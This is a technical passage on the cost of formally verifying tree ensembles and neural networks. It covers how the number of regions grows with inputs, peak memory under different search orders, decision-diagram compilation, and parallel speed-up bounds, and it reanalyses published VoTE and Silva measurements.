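which is smaller than the original $2^u$ only if $u > 2d$. With five inputs, cutting reduces this worst-case count as soon as there are more than 10 unstable neurons. With 784 inputs there would have to be more than 1,568.

Branch and bound needs far fewer boxes than an even grid when its bounds are tight, because it cuts only the boxes that remain undecided. Suppose a property comes close to failing at just one point, and the verifier halves one input's range at a time. In the best case, it verifies the half without that point immediately. Shrinking all five ranges to 1/1,024 of their width then takes 50 cuts and about 100 boxes, whereas an equally fine even grid has $1{,}024^5$ boxes, or about $10^{15}$. If the output is close to the limit along a whole surface, the verifier must cut every box along it, and the number of these boxes grows like $k^{d-1}$.

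Each cut also improves the bounds less when there are many inputs. If all inputs have equal weights, halving one input's range narrows a first-layer neuron's span by 10 percent with five inputs and by 0.06 percent with 784.

### Six inputs and 784 inputs

The first version of VoTE, from 2018, handled only random forests. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, tested it on two problems and repeated the tests a year later with an improved version. In one problem, the forest predicts from six inputs whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The other is MNIST. A box around a whole image was too much for the tool, so they let only a window of 5 by 5 pixels vary at a time and slid the window across the image. The figures for the largest forest, with 25 trees of depth 20, were:

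| | Collision | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the model | 6 | 784 |
| Inputs varying at once | 6 | 25 |
| Margin | 0.05 on a scale of length 1 or 2 | 1 grey level out of 255 |
| Regions to check | 3,000 | up to 6 million |
| Time, 2018 version | 5,499 s | 17,411 s |
| Time, 2019 version | 2,520 s | 1,552 s |

Although the totals for six and 784 inputs are similar, the 2019 version took 0.84 seconds per collision region and only about 0.3 milliseconds per window, nearly 3,000 times less. More inputs vary in a window, but each varies so little that few thresholds fall within its range.

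The digit forests took longer to verify than the collision forests in the 2018 version, but less time in the 2019 version. This is mainly because visiting the smallest pieces first made verification 4 to 11 times faster for the digit forests and only 1.3 to 2.5 times faster for the collision forests.

Robustness within every window is a weaker property than robustness over the whole box, because it does not cover two pixels at opposite corners changing together. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani put the number of altered images they covered at about $2^{34}$ per original, compared with $2^{784}$ in the full box. With the bounding step added later, VoTE could treat each image as a single query, as in the comparison with Silva.

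To isolate the effect of the number of inputs, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE with a property that is always true and counted the reachable combinations of leaves over the whole domain. The trees had depth 10. With six inputs, the count rose exponentially as they added trees, but each new tree multiplied it by less than the one before. With 784 inputs, the growth did not slow down, because a new tree can test pixels that no earlier tree uses. VoTE finished with four trees, but they stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours.

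### From one pixel to 150,528 values

The competition benchmark for VGG-16 covers a far wider range of region sizes, from a single pixel to all 150,528 values of an image. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that the largest region in the benchmark's first edition varied just over 95,000 values, because varying all of them caused a problem in the program that reads the property files. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists queries that vary all 150,528. Ladner and colleagues report that teams were still entering the benchmark in 2026.

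Unlike a ReLU in a fully connected network, each ReLU in the first layer of VGG-16 takes only 27 input values, so its weighted sum changes by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of 27 absolute weights, however large the image is. Perturbing more pixels affects more first-layer ReLUs, from at most 576 for one pixel to all 3.2 million for the whole image.

α,β-CROWN's total of 18 solved queries on this benchmark in 2025 counts proofs and counterexamples alike. Enlarging a region can only add counterexamples, and a quick attack may find one without any proof search. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 18 solved queries that the tool can usually prove robustness when every value varies.

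### Properties over the whole domain

Verifying local robustness means checking many small regions, but some requirements apply to every possible input, so the region to check is the whole domain. For example, a classifier's probabilities must always lie between 0 and 1. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's random forests passed this check in a fraction of a second, because a forest averages leaf values that are already probabilities, and the bounds are enough to prove the requirement without any splitting.

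For gradient boosting machines, the bounds were too loose, and VoTE had to go through the reachable combinations. On the collision problem, one query over the whole domain took 8,750 seconds for a model with 25 trees of depth 15. That was 17 times as long as checking local robustness around all 3,000 test points on the same model, which took 511 seconds. On the digits, VoTE could not complete the whole-domain query for gradient boosting machines.

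Fairness is another requirement on the whole domain. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) define it by comparing two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ in a sensitive attribute such as race or age. Each other attribute $i$ may differ by at most a tolerance $\epsilon_i$. If the model's confidence in its prediction for $x$ is above a limit $\kappa$, it must make the same prediction for $x'$. Without this limit, almost any model would fail once there is a tolerance, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close.

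Their tool, BoxQTE, computes the share of inputs for which the requirement holds, so it can't stop at the first counterexample. They tested it on boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five datasets with 6 to 20 attributes. BoxQTE finished in all 25 settings within the limit of 600 seconds, using up to 17 parallel tasks. Increasing the tolerance from zero to a tenth of each numerical attribute's range had a large effect:

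| Dataset and sensitive attribute | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes, age | 26.4 s | 121.9 s |
| Incomes, race | under 0.1 s | 89.7 s |
| Bank customers, age | 101.9 s | 187.6 s |
| Law students, race | 226.3 s | 557.2 s |
| Law students, gender | under 0.1 s | 542.6 s |

In the two fastest cases, no pair of inputs violated the requirement when only the sensitive attribute could change, and the solver established this almost immediately. With a tolerance, the other attributes can change too, so a pair can cross a decision boundary even if race or gender has no effect on the prediction. BoxQTE then has to examine many more pairs of boxes. Raising $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 0.7 removes uncertain predictions from the count, which cut the time for the first case from 121.9 seconds to 56.7.

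Zhao and colleagues also compared BoxQTE with a method that keeps cutting the domain into smaller regions until none contains a violation. This method finished in 5 of the 25 settings when it halved a randomly chosen attribute, and in 9 when it cut at the trees' own thresholds. Without a tolerance, the threshold variant was sometimes faster than BoxQTE. With a tolerance, no variant finished in any setting. A likely reason is that the unfair regions then end at a threshold plus or minus the tolerance, where the trees have no threshold to cut at.

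Kumar's study of ground movement in earthquakes compares a solver with a grid of test points for checking a model with only four inputs. The model has 100 trees of depth 5, and one requirement is that it not predict movement at sites more than 2.5 km from a riverbank or other free face when the shaking is weak. A grid with 200 values per input has 1.6 billion points. Evaluating them took 184 seconds and found no violation. The solver Z3 found a violation in 0.19 seconds, in a region less than 5 metres wide along the distance axis, where the grid's points are about 17 metres apart.

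A grid four times as fine would have points inside the sliver, but it would need $4^4 = 256$ times as many evaluations, which would take about 13 hours at the same speed. A grid over six inputs at that spacing would need $800^6$ points, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$.

A solver can also be slow when a model has few inputs. Kumar checked the same distance requirement on an explainable boosting machine, which adds up values from lookup tables for single inputs and pairs of inputs. The check took 1,331 seconds, again with four inputs, because the tables produce a much larger formula.

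Some properties over the whole domain can be checked one tree at a time instead of one region at a time. Kumar requires that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk. Checking this directly on the whole ensemble took 480 seconds for a model trained to comply. But if no single tree's output falls as the shaking increases, the sum of the outputs cannot fall either, and checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. This method can prove the property but not refute it, because one tree's output may fall slightly while the others' outputs rise by more.

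### When every input can be tried

Trying every input is infeasible for images but feasible for some very small language models. A model that reads $K$ tokens from a vocabulary of $v$ has $v^K$ possible inputs. With $v = 64$ and $K = 4$, there are about 17 million, which a computer can try easily, but raising $K$ to 10 increases the number to about $10^{18}$.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of $K$ numbers. The bounds cover accuracy over all inputs, so the model may be wrong on some of them. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows with $v^K$, where $v$ is the number of possible tokens. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. It can therefore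 treat many lists together, and in one version the work grows with $v^3$. For 64 tokens, $v^3$ is about 262,000.

Across 102 proof strategies and 151 trained models, shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy. The shorter proofs replaced parts of the weight matrices with simpler approximations and bounded the worst-case error. The remaining errors have no evident structure, so the proof has to assume that they all push the output in the wrong direction at once.

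## What fills the memory during verification?

Peak memory depends mainly on how many unfinished subproblems the verifier stores at once, which depends on the order in which it works through them. The verifier can erase each subproblem after settling it and reuse the space, so a search that runs for an hour need not use more memory than one that runs for a minute. The model and the test data also take up memory, but they stay the same size throughout the search.

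### One path or the whole frontier

The subproblems of a branch-and-bound search form a tree, with the original region at the root and new branches at every split. For an ensemble of 25 decision trees of depth 5, the worst case is that every combination of leaves is possible, which gives a search tree with 25 levels and 32 branches at every split.

Depth-first search follows one branch to the end before it tries the next. It stores the current subproblem and the untried siblings at each level, at most $25 \times 31 + 1 = 776$ subproblems. Breadth-first search finishes each level before it starts the next, so it has to store a whole level, and level $n$ contains $32^n$ subproblems.

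On MNIST, each subproblem is a box with 784 intervals. If each interval takes two 8-byte numbers, a box takes about 12.5 KB:

| Search | Subproblems stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first, at most | 776 | 10 MB |
| Breadth-first, level 3 | 33,000 | 0.4 GB |
| Breadth-first, level 4 | 1 million | 13 GB |
| Breadth-first, level 5 | 34 million | 421 GB |
| Breadth-first, level 25 | $4 \times 10^{37}$ | $5 \times 10^{32}$ GB |

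The largest machines available for the VoTE experiments had 384 GiB (412 GB) of memory, so breadth-first search would run out at the fifth of the 25 levels. Depth-first search would never run out of memory, but it would need $10^{24}$ years to visit all the leaves.

Best-first search always takes the open subproblem ranked most urgent, usually the one with the lowest bound. Each split removes one subproblem from the list and adds 32, so the list grows by 31 each time until subproblems begin to pass. If the bounds improve only slightly from one level to the next, the search keeps returning to the upper levels and stores almost as much as breadth-first search.

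### Why VoTE needs so little

VoTE is recursive, so it searches depth-first. A call splits its region and waits while another call handles one of the pieces. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that its memory use grows linearly with the number of trees, because that number limits how deeply calls can nest.

To see why, let $M(B)$ be the memory a call needs when $B$ trees remain. The call stores a list of at most $k$ pieces, one for each leaf of the chosen tree, and this takes at most some fixed amount $c$. It then handles the pieces one at a time with $B - 1$ trees remaining, and each piece reuses the space of the one before. Therefore

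$$M(B) \le M(B-1) + c, \quad\text{and so}\quad M(B) \le cB + M(0).$$

Each extra tree therefore adds a fixed amount to the memory, although it can multiply the running time by $k$.

In the MNIST measurements, increasing the number of trees from 25 to 75 at depth 5 raised VoTE's peak memory use only from 65 to 68 MB. The program and the test images probably take up most of that memory, whatever the number of trees. The linear bound does not extend to depth, since each extra level doubles the number of leaves in a full tree. Even so, going from depth 5 to depth 10 with 25 trees raised the peak only to 96 MB.

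### How Silva searches

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) describes how Silva goes through the ensemble one tree at a time, keeping a list of boxes that together cover the whole input region. The list starts with a single box. At each tree, Silva works out which labels the ensemble could still give in each box. If the original label is impossible, the search ends and Silva returns the box as a set of counterexamples. If the original label is the only one possible, the box stays on the list unchanged. Otherwise, Silva replaces the box with the pieces that the current tree's leaves cut from it.

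This is breadth-first search, with one level per tree. The published algorithm also keeps boxes that have already passed. In the two-tree example from the first section, its list would contain pieces A, B and C after the first tree, then A, C and the overlap of B with leaf Q after the second, although A and C had needed no further work. VoTE can discard A as soon as A passes.

*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes the same search as stacking the trees, so that each leaf of one tree becomes the root of the next and the number of leaves grows rapidly. The paper also notes a benefit of Silva's approach, which is that when a timeout stops the search, Silva returns a sound list of all the labels it has not yet ruled out. A user might learn that a digit can only be a 2 or a 7, which is more informative than learning only that the query timed out.

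The difference in search order probably explains why Silva used 755 times as much memory as VoTE on the forest of 75 trees. It does not explain why Silva's peak memory use was almost the same, between 51 and 53 GB, on all three forests with unsolved images. The number of unsolved images per forest ranged from 9 to 91.

The 60-second timeout may explain the similar memory peaks. Peak memory depends on the worst single image, so 91 hard images need not produce a higher peak than 9. If Silva fills memory at a steady rate until the timeout, every forest with at least one unsolved image would reach about the same peak. At 12.5 KB per box, 51 GB holds about 4 million boxes, so Silva would have to create 68,000 per second to fill it in 60 seconds.

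This explanation is an inference, and the other measurements only partly support it. The largest gradient boosting machine left 73 images unsolved, but its memory use peaked at 35 GB. Silva may create boxes more slowly on this model because it has to evaluate 150 trees for each box. Ranzato and Zanella also note that boosted trees of this type have many more reachable leaves than random forests. If so, a forest of 75 trees should also fill memory more slowly than one of 50, but its peak was only 3 percent lower.

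A memory limit on the job could also explain the peak, because the measurements exclude anything the system has moved to disk. Repeating the runs with a 120-second timeout would help distinguish the two explanations. The peak should roughly double if the timeout is responsible and stay near 51 GB if a memory limit is.

### What best-first search gains

Silva's implementation estimates which boxes on its list are most likely to contain a counterexample and checks those first. Ranzato and Zanella point out that this saves time only if a counterexample exists, since otherwise Silva has to rule out every box anyway.

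Suppose a region has 32 branches, the only counterexample is in the last one, and proving each of the others takes 1,000 subproblems. Depth-first search would go through 31,000 subproblems before reaching that branch, while best-first search with a good estimate might go there almost immediately. Depth-first search can get some of this benefit without extra memory by first trying the sibling that seems most likely to contain a counterexample. But if it chooses the wrong branch near the root, it has to finish that branch before trying another.

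Best-first search also gives a better partial result when time runs out. The lowest bound among the open subproblems is a guaranteed lower bound for all of them. If four subproblems have bounds of −8, −3, −1 and −0.5, the guarantee is −8, and the search can raise it only by working on the first. Best-first search always chooses that one, whereas depth-first search might spend an hour on the last.

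A verifier can combine best-first and depth-first search. *Certifiably Optimal Sparse Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2020), which applies branch and bound to a problem in statistics, sets a cap on the number of open subproblems. Its algorithm searches best-first below the cap, switches to depth-first when the list exceeds it, and switches back once the list is short enough. Even drastic changes to the cap hardly affected performance. The cap may matter more in model verification, but the method works for any branch-and-bound search.

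### Keeping the queue small

For neural networks, the size of each stored subproblem can matter as much as the number of subproblems. A verifier can describe a subproblem by listing the neurons it has split on and the state it chose for each. With 30 splits at 4 bytes each, the list takes 120 bytes. But a verifier that stores only this list has to recompute the bounds on every neuron when it returns to the subproblem.

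Storing the limits saves that work but takes space. With two 4-byte limits per neuron, an ACAS Xu network needs 2.4 KB per subproblem. The 3.2 million ReLUs in the first layer of VGG-16 need about 26 MB, so 10,000 open subproblems would take 260 GB for that layer alone. A verifier can save space by storing only the limits that differ from those of the parent subproblem.

The verifier can also move part of the queue elsewhere. In a best-first search, the least urgent subproblems may wait a long time, so the verifier can write them to disk in large batches and read them back when needed. A verifier that computes bounds on a GPU can keep the queue in main memory and transfer only the next batch to the GPU.

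If memory still runs out, the operating system may move some data to disk regardless of which subproblems come next, which can slow the search severely. If that does not free enough space, Linux kills a process, often the one using the most memory. A killed verifier gives no answer, so the query counts as unsolved, as it does after a timeout. If one process handles the whole test set, a single hard image can prevent it from checking any of the images that follow. Running each query as a separate process with its own memory limit avoids this.

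### One diagram for the whole ensemble

The methods above discard their subproblems once they have an answer. Another approach turns the whole ensemble into a single decision diagram and keeps it. A decision diagram resembles a decision tree, except that branches can merge when the rest of the computation is the same.

In the two-tree example, the thresholds divide the inputs into nine cells, but the sum of the trees takes only four values: 2, 3, 5 and 6. One diagram for this sum has six tests and four end points. The smallest value is 2, so the sum is always above zero. The same diagram shows that the sum exceeds 5 exactly when $3 < x_1 \le 4$ and $x_2 \le 7$, which are the conditions on the path to the value 6.

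*Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025) gives an example in which four trees that classify iris flowers have 11 tests in total and the equivalent diagram has two. The diagram can be this small because it stores only the winning class, not the number of votes. A program can use the diagram to explain individual predictions, check properties, and decide whether two ensembles always agree.

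Building the diagram saves time only if there are enough queries. If the diagram takes an hour to build and then answers each query in 0.01 seconds, while an ordinary search takes 1 second per query, the diagram becomes faster overall after about 3,600 queries.

The diagram can also become far too large to build. Suppose 30 trees each test a different input once and output 0 or 1. The sum of their outputs has 31 possible values, and the diagram needs 465 tests. If the first tree instead outputs 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4, and so on, doubling each time, every combination of outputs has a different sum. The diagram then needs $2^{30}$ end points, more than a billion, although the ensemble still has only 30 tests.

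Naik and Garg encountered this problem when they counted sensitive regions. They tested 3,194 cases, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, and allowed 4 GB of memory and 30 minutes for each case. Using a single diagram for the whole ensemble was fast on small models but solved only 153 cases. XCount, which uses separate diagrams for the subproblems, solved 1,552, and the best general counting program solved 721. XCount's success rate fell as the ensembles grew, and it solved less than half of the cases with more than 400 different tests in the ensemble.

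Each subproblem in XCount compares two settings of the sensitive features. Fixing these settings makes some branches of the trees unreachable, so the diagrams are smaller. XCount also subtracts the two versions of each tree before adding up the differences, so a tree that never tests a sensitive feature contributes zero. In an experiment on income data, XCount solved 345 of 509 cases, but only 197 when it added up the trees before subtracting.

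The same region can appear in several subproblems, so XCount cannot just add up the counts. Storing every region to remove duplicates could exhaust memory again, so XCount keeps a random sample instead. When the sample is about to exceed its limit, XCount discards each region with probability one half and halves the sampling rate. If 5,000 regions remain at a rate of 1 in 1,024, the estimate is about 5.1 million.

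In these experiments, XCount's estimate had to be within 10 percent of the true count with a probability of at least 90 percent. For that requirement, Naik and Garg's formula limits the sample to about 6,600 regions. Each region is a list of yes-or-no answers to the ensemble's tests, which numbered at most 4,597, so the whole sample takes less than 4 MB.

### How many workers fit on one machine

If each of several workers runs its own search, a machine with $C$ cores and $M$ bytes of memory can safely run about

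$$\min\left(C,\ \frac{M}{m}\right)$$

workers at once, where $m$ is the peak memory of one worker. For Silva on the larger forests, with a peak of up to 53 GB, a machine with 32 cores and 412 GB has room for seven workers, and 25 cores stay idle. For VoTE on the forest of 75 trees, 32 separate copies would need only 2.2 GB. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani left Silva out of their experiments on 32 cores because of its memory use.

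More than seven copies of Silva might fit in memory if they did not all reach their peak together, but 32 probably would not. On the forest of 75 trees, Silva spent 56 percent of its time on images it failed to solve, so about 18 of 32 workers would be busy with such an image at any moment. If each worker's memory use rises steadily to 51 GB over the 60 seconds, these 18 would need an average of about 460 GB in total, which is more than the machine has.

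## When do independent regions give a near-linear speed-up?

If there is enough memory to run a worker on every core, the simplest way to use the cores is to give each worker its own regions. In the MNIST experiments, for example, the query for one image does not depend on the answer for any other. Each worker can therefore run an unchanged verifier, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that the outcome is the same as if one worker had checked the regions in turn.

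Let $T_1$ be the wall-clock time with one worker and $T_N$ the time with $N$ workers. The speed-up and the efficiency are

$$S_N = \frac{T_1}{T_N}, \qquad E_N = \frac{S_N}{N}.$$

If 32 workers cut a run from 3,200 seconds to 125, the speed-up is 25.6 and the efficiency is 80 percent. The run finishes sooner but uses 4,000 core-seconds, 800 more than one worker would have needed.

### The part that only one worker does

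Every run includes some work that the workers don't share, such as loading the model and the test data. Suppose this takes $s$ seconds. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that such work limits what extra processors can achieve. Amdahl's law, written in seconds, is

$$T_N = s + \frac{T_1 - s}{N},$$

so the speed-up can never exceed $T_1/s$. In a run of 100 seconds with 5 seconds of loading, 32 workers give a speed-up of 12.5 and 1,000 workers give 19.6. No number of workers can reach 20.

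The limit is less severe when users verify more regions with the extra workers. In the same 100 seconds, 32 workers could load the model once, which takes 5 seconds, and then do 95 × 32 = 3,040 seconds of verification. One worker would need 3,045 seconds for the same work, so the speed-up is about 30. John Gustafson made this argument in 1988, and it applies well to verification because a larger test set rarely takes much longer to load.

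### The longest region

Loading times are usually short, and the hardest region is often a greater obstacle. Suppose the regions wait in a queue and each worker takes the next one as soon as it is free. Let $W$ be the total time for all regions on one worker, and $p$ the time for the longest. Then

$$\max\!\left(\frac{W}{N},\, p\right) \;\le\; T_N \;\le\; \frac{W}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)p.$$

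The lower limit holds because $N$ workers can at best share the work equally, and because one worker has to finish the longest region alone. The upper limit follows from an argument in Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966). Suppose the last region to finish takes $q$ seconds. No worker was idle before it started, since an idle worker would have taken it. The workers had therefore done at most $W - q$ seconds of work, so the last region started no later than $(W - q)/N$ and finished no later than $(W - q)/N + q$. This is largest when $q = p$, which gives the upper limit.

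The upper limit is Amdahl's formula with $p$ in place of $s$. In the worst case, the longest region starts when everything else is nearly done, leaving the other workers idle.

The order of the queue can greatly affect the speed-up. Suppose 32 workers have to check 3,100 regions of 1 second each and one region of 100 seconds. If the long region comes first, one worker spends 100 seconds on it while the other 31 check the rest, and the speed-up is exactly 32. If it comes last, it starts after 96 seconds and the run takes 196 seconds, for a speed-up of about 16.

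Graham states that running tasks from longest to shortest on $N$ workers takes at most $4/3 - 1/(3N)$ times the shortest possible time, compared with $2 - 1/N$ for an arbitrary order. For 32 workers, these bounds are 1.32 and 1.97. Each region's running time is unknown in advance, but sorting by a rough estimate, such as the number of unstable neurons, could put most of the hard regions first.

Graham mainly studied tasks that have to wait for other tasks. With such tasks, adding a processor or shortening every task can make the whole job take longer. This can't happen with independent regions in a fixed order.

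Dividing $W$ by the upper limit gives a guaranteed speed-up,

$$S_N \ge \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,p/W}.$$

To guarantee an efficiency of 90 percent, the total work $W$ must be at least $9(N-1)p$. If the longest region takes 60 seconds, the minimum is 4.7 hours of work for 32 workers and 150 hours for 1,000.

Some verification problems are large enough for a near-linear speed-up. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes an attempt to prove that an aircraft steered by neural networks never comes too close to another. The paper divides the unsafe situations by position, both speeds, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion. This gives about 1.27 million combinations, or about 9,900 regions for each of the server's 128 virtual processors. The workload was close to ideal for parallel search, although the proof failed because the system turned out to be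 unsafe.

### Workers that wait for each other

The bounds assume that workers never need one another's results. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020), by Devos, Meert and Davis, divides a tree ensemble's input domain into parts that need very little data exchange, so a cluster of machines can work on them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe their approach as similar.

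The speed-up can be much smaller when the parts are not independent, as in ordinary software. In *VERDICT* (2026), AI agents verify the functions of a program in parallel, but functions call one another, so the agents have to reconcile their results. With 32 agents, the geometric mean speed-up over six programs was only 4.9. On one program with long chains of calls, the first round of work alone would have allowed a speed-up of 19, but reconciliation reduced it to 7. On a program with short chains, the speed-up was about 12.

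Workers can also slow each other down without exchanging any results, because they share memory, caches and electrical power. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2019), in *Reliable Benchmarking*, measured this by running separate copies of a software verifier, which did not communicate, on a machine with two eight-core chips. Verifying 2,414 programs took 16 hours of CPU time in total with one copy running at a time, and 20 hours with eight copies on one chip. This 22 percent increase reduces the best possible speed-up from 8 to 6.6. With both chips full, the total was 22 hours, and the team did not find out why using the second chip made a difference.

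These measurements used a fixed clock speed. Most processors run faster when few of their cores are busy, and turning this feature on raised the increase for eight copies from 22 to 39 percent. Two copies that shared one physical core, which the operating system presents as two virtual cores, took 53 percent more CPU time than on separate cores, so together they did the work of 1.3 cores. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler warn that the percentages apply only to their tool and machine. For instance, a calculator program that used less than 1 MB of memory did not slow down when the second chip was busy.

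A shared service can limit the speed-up more than shared hardware does. *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) describes a system that checks mathematical proofs for many clients at once. On 32 cores, 32 workers checked 24 times as many pieces of proof per minute as one worker. But each worker first had to start a session, and the median time to start one with a large library loaded rose from 6 seconds on an idle machine to 156 seconds with 32 workers. Including this start-up time, the 32 workers checked 15 pieces per second instead of 53.

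### VoTE on 32 cores

For tree ensembles, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated their single-core MNIST measurements on 32 cores, with one image per task and the same timeout of 60 seconds. The last two columns of the table follow from the measured times:

| Model | Trees | Depth | 1 core (s) | 32 cores (s) | Unsolved, 1 core | Unsolved, 32 cores | Speed-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
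| Random forest | 25 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9% |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 21 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 16% |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 1,234 | 84 | 6 | 13 | 14.7 | 46% |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 4,101 | 249 | 20 | 36 | 16.5 | 51% |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 7,860 | 296 | 84 | 95 | 26.6 | 83% |
| Gradient boosting | 50 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Gradient boosting | 75 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
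| Gradient boosting | 75 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Gradient boosting | 100 | 10 | 83 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 20% |
| Gradient boosting | 150 | 10 | 6,795 | 282 | 68 | 79 | 24.1 | 75% |

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the speed-ups as near-linear, which is fair only for the two heaviest models. The speed-ups for the other eight range from 2 to 16.5.

Memory was not an obstacle on any model, as the peak rose by only 8 to 39 MB. On the forest of 75 trees, it rose from 68 to 104 MB, or about 1.2 MB for each additional worker. The increase per worker was probably this small because all workers shared one copy of the model and the images. A search path through 75 trees takes about 0.9 MB if it stores one 12.5 KB box per tree.

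We can learn little about parallel search from the smallest models. The times are in whole seconds, so a fall from 2 seconds to 1 could be a speed-up of between 1 and 5 times. Loading the model and the images also takes up much of these short runs.

The boosted model with 100 trees took 13 seconds on 32 cores, probably because of a single hard image. Loading the model can't explain it, because by Amdahl's formula loading would have to take 10.7 seconds. The model with 75 trees of the same depth finished its whole run in 2 seconds, so loading 100 trees should take 3 seconds at most. A hard image fits the scheduling bounds if the slowest of the 10,500 images took between 10.7 and 13 seconds, which is at least an eighth of the time for the whole test set on one core.

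### How the timeout evens out the work

For the forest of 50 trees of depth 5, six images remained unsolved on one core, so the longest task took the full 60 seconds. The run therefore takes at least 60 seconds on any number of cores, which limits the speed-up to 1,234/60, or about 21. The measured speed-up was 14.7.

On the forest of 75 trees, the 84 timeouts made up nearly two thirds of the single-core time. With so many tasks of equal length, the cores could share the work almost evenly. The same limit on speed-up, $W/p$, is 131 for this model, far above what 32 cores could reach.

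The workload is even partly because of the timeout. If the limit had been an hour and just one of the 84 images had taken the full hour, $W$ would have risen to 11,400 seconds. The run would then have taken at least an hour, so the speed-up could not have exceeded 3.2. Many very hard images would limit the speed-up less than a few. If all 84 had taken the full hour, there would again have been enough long tasks for every core, and the bounds would guarantee a speed-up of at least 23.

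### Did the cores slow one another down?

The parallel runs left more images unsolved on every model that had timeouts, so the two runs did not do the same work. The scheduling bounds offer a way to test whether interference between the cores was responsible, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani believe. If each image took as long on 32 cores as on one, the parallel times should lie between these limits:

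| Model | Shortest possible (s) | Longest possible (s) | Measured (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 50 trees, depth 5 | 60 | 97 | 84 |
| Random forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 128 | 186 | 249 |
| Random forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 246 | 304 | 296 |
| Gradient boosting, 150 trees, depth 10 | 212 | 270 | 282 |

Two of the four runs took longer than the bounds allow. The forest of 50 trees of depth 10 took 249 seconds, so the cores must have done at least 6,100 seconds of work, about 2,000 more than the single core did. The 16 additional timeouts can explain at most 16 × 60 = 960 seconds of the difference, so other images must have taken longer too. This supports interference as the explanation. If every image slowed down by the same factor, that factor was at least 1.7.

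Part of the slowdown may come from lower clock speeds when more cores are busy. The cluster used the Xeon Gold 6130, which runs at up to 3.7 GHz with one busy core and 2.8 GHz with all 16 busy, according to WikiChip's *Xeon Gold 6130*. If the cluster allowed these speeds, each core was up to 1.32 times slower in the parallel run, and the 32 cores did the work of as few as about 24 cores running at full speed.

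The forest of 75 trees nevertheless reached a speed-up of 26.6. This is possible because a timeout lasts 60 seconds regardless of core speed. A lower clock speed therefore doesn't lengthen the 84 timeouts, though it makes a few more images time out. Comparing equal work would require lengthening the timeout on 32 cores by the same factor, to 79 seconds. Everything would then slow down equally, and the speed-up could not exceed 24.

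When Beyer and colleagues compare running times, they discard queries that time out, which removes the distortion but also excludes the hardest queries.

A lower clock speed could explain the boosted model's 282 seconds, but not the 249 seconds of the forest of depth 10, since a slowdown by a factor of 1.32 would give at most about 215 seconds. Competition for memory could account for the rest, because trees of depth 10 can have 32 times as many leaves as trees of depth 5, and the cores have to read much more data.

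The hardware also rules out core sharing as a cause. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani thank the National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) in Linköping for computing time, and their description matches NSC's *Tetralith* cluster. Each machine in that cluster has two of these chips with 16 physical cores each, enough for one core per worker with 32 workers. But users can share a machine unless they reserve all of it. If other people's programs were running during the single-core measurements, that core was probably slower than 3.7 GHz, and the gap between the two runs was smaller.

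The test also depends on how the cores received their images. If each core had a fixed share from the start, a core with four of the 36 timed-out images would need 240 seconds, close to the measured 249, even without interference. A fixed share is unlikely, though, because the forest of 75 trees had 95 timeouts in 296 seconds, so no core can have had five. With an average of three per core, a fixed random division would almost certainly have given some core five or more. The cores may still have taken images in small batches, in which case the longest task would be a batch and the upper limits would be higher. A log of the time for each image in both runs would settle the question.

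### How much larger a model can more cores handle?

A speed-up of 32 lets a user check 32 times as many images in the same time, but it does not make models 32 times larger affordable. Suppose each unit of model size, such as a tree or a neuron, multiplies the cost by $g$. Adding $k$ units then multiplies it by $g^k$. If the speed-up is fully linear, $N$ workers can compensate for a factor of $N$, so they pay for

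$$k = \frac{\log N}{\log g}$$

additional units. If every unit doubles the cost, 32 workers pay for 5 more units and 1,000 workers for 10. Doubling the number of workers always buys just one more unit, whether it means going from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

VoTE's single-core times give rough values of $g$ for trees:

| Models compared | Cost multiplier per tree | Extra trees, speed-up of 32 | Extra trees, speed-up of 1,000 |
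|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, depth 5, 25 to 50 trees | 1.27 | 14 | 29 |
| Random forest, depth 5, 50 to 75 trees | 1.08 | 47 | 93 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 10, 75 to 100 trees | 1.10 | 37 | 74 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 10, 100 to 150 trees | 1.09 | 39 | 78 |

The second row is much too optimistic. The forest of 75 trees appears quick to verify only because VoTE timed out after a minute on each of 84 images. The first row is more reliable because it has only six timeouts, but it covers only two models and one dataset.

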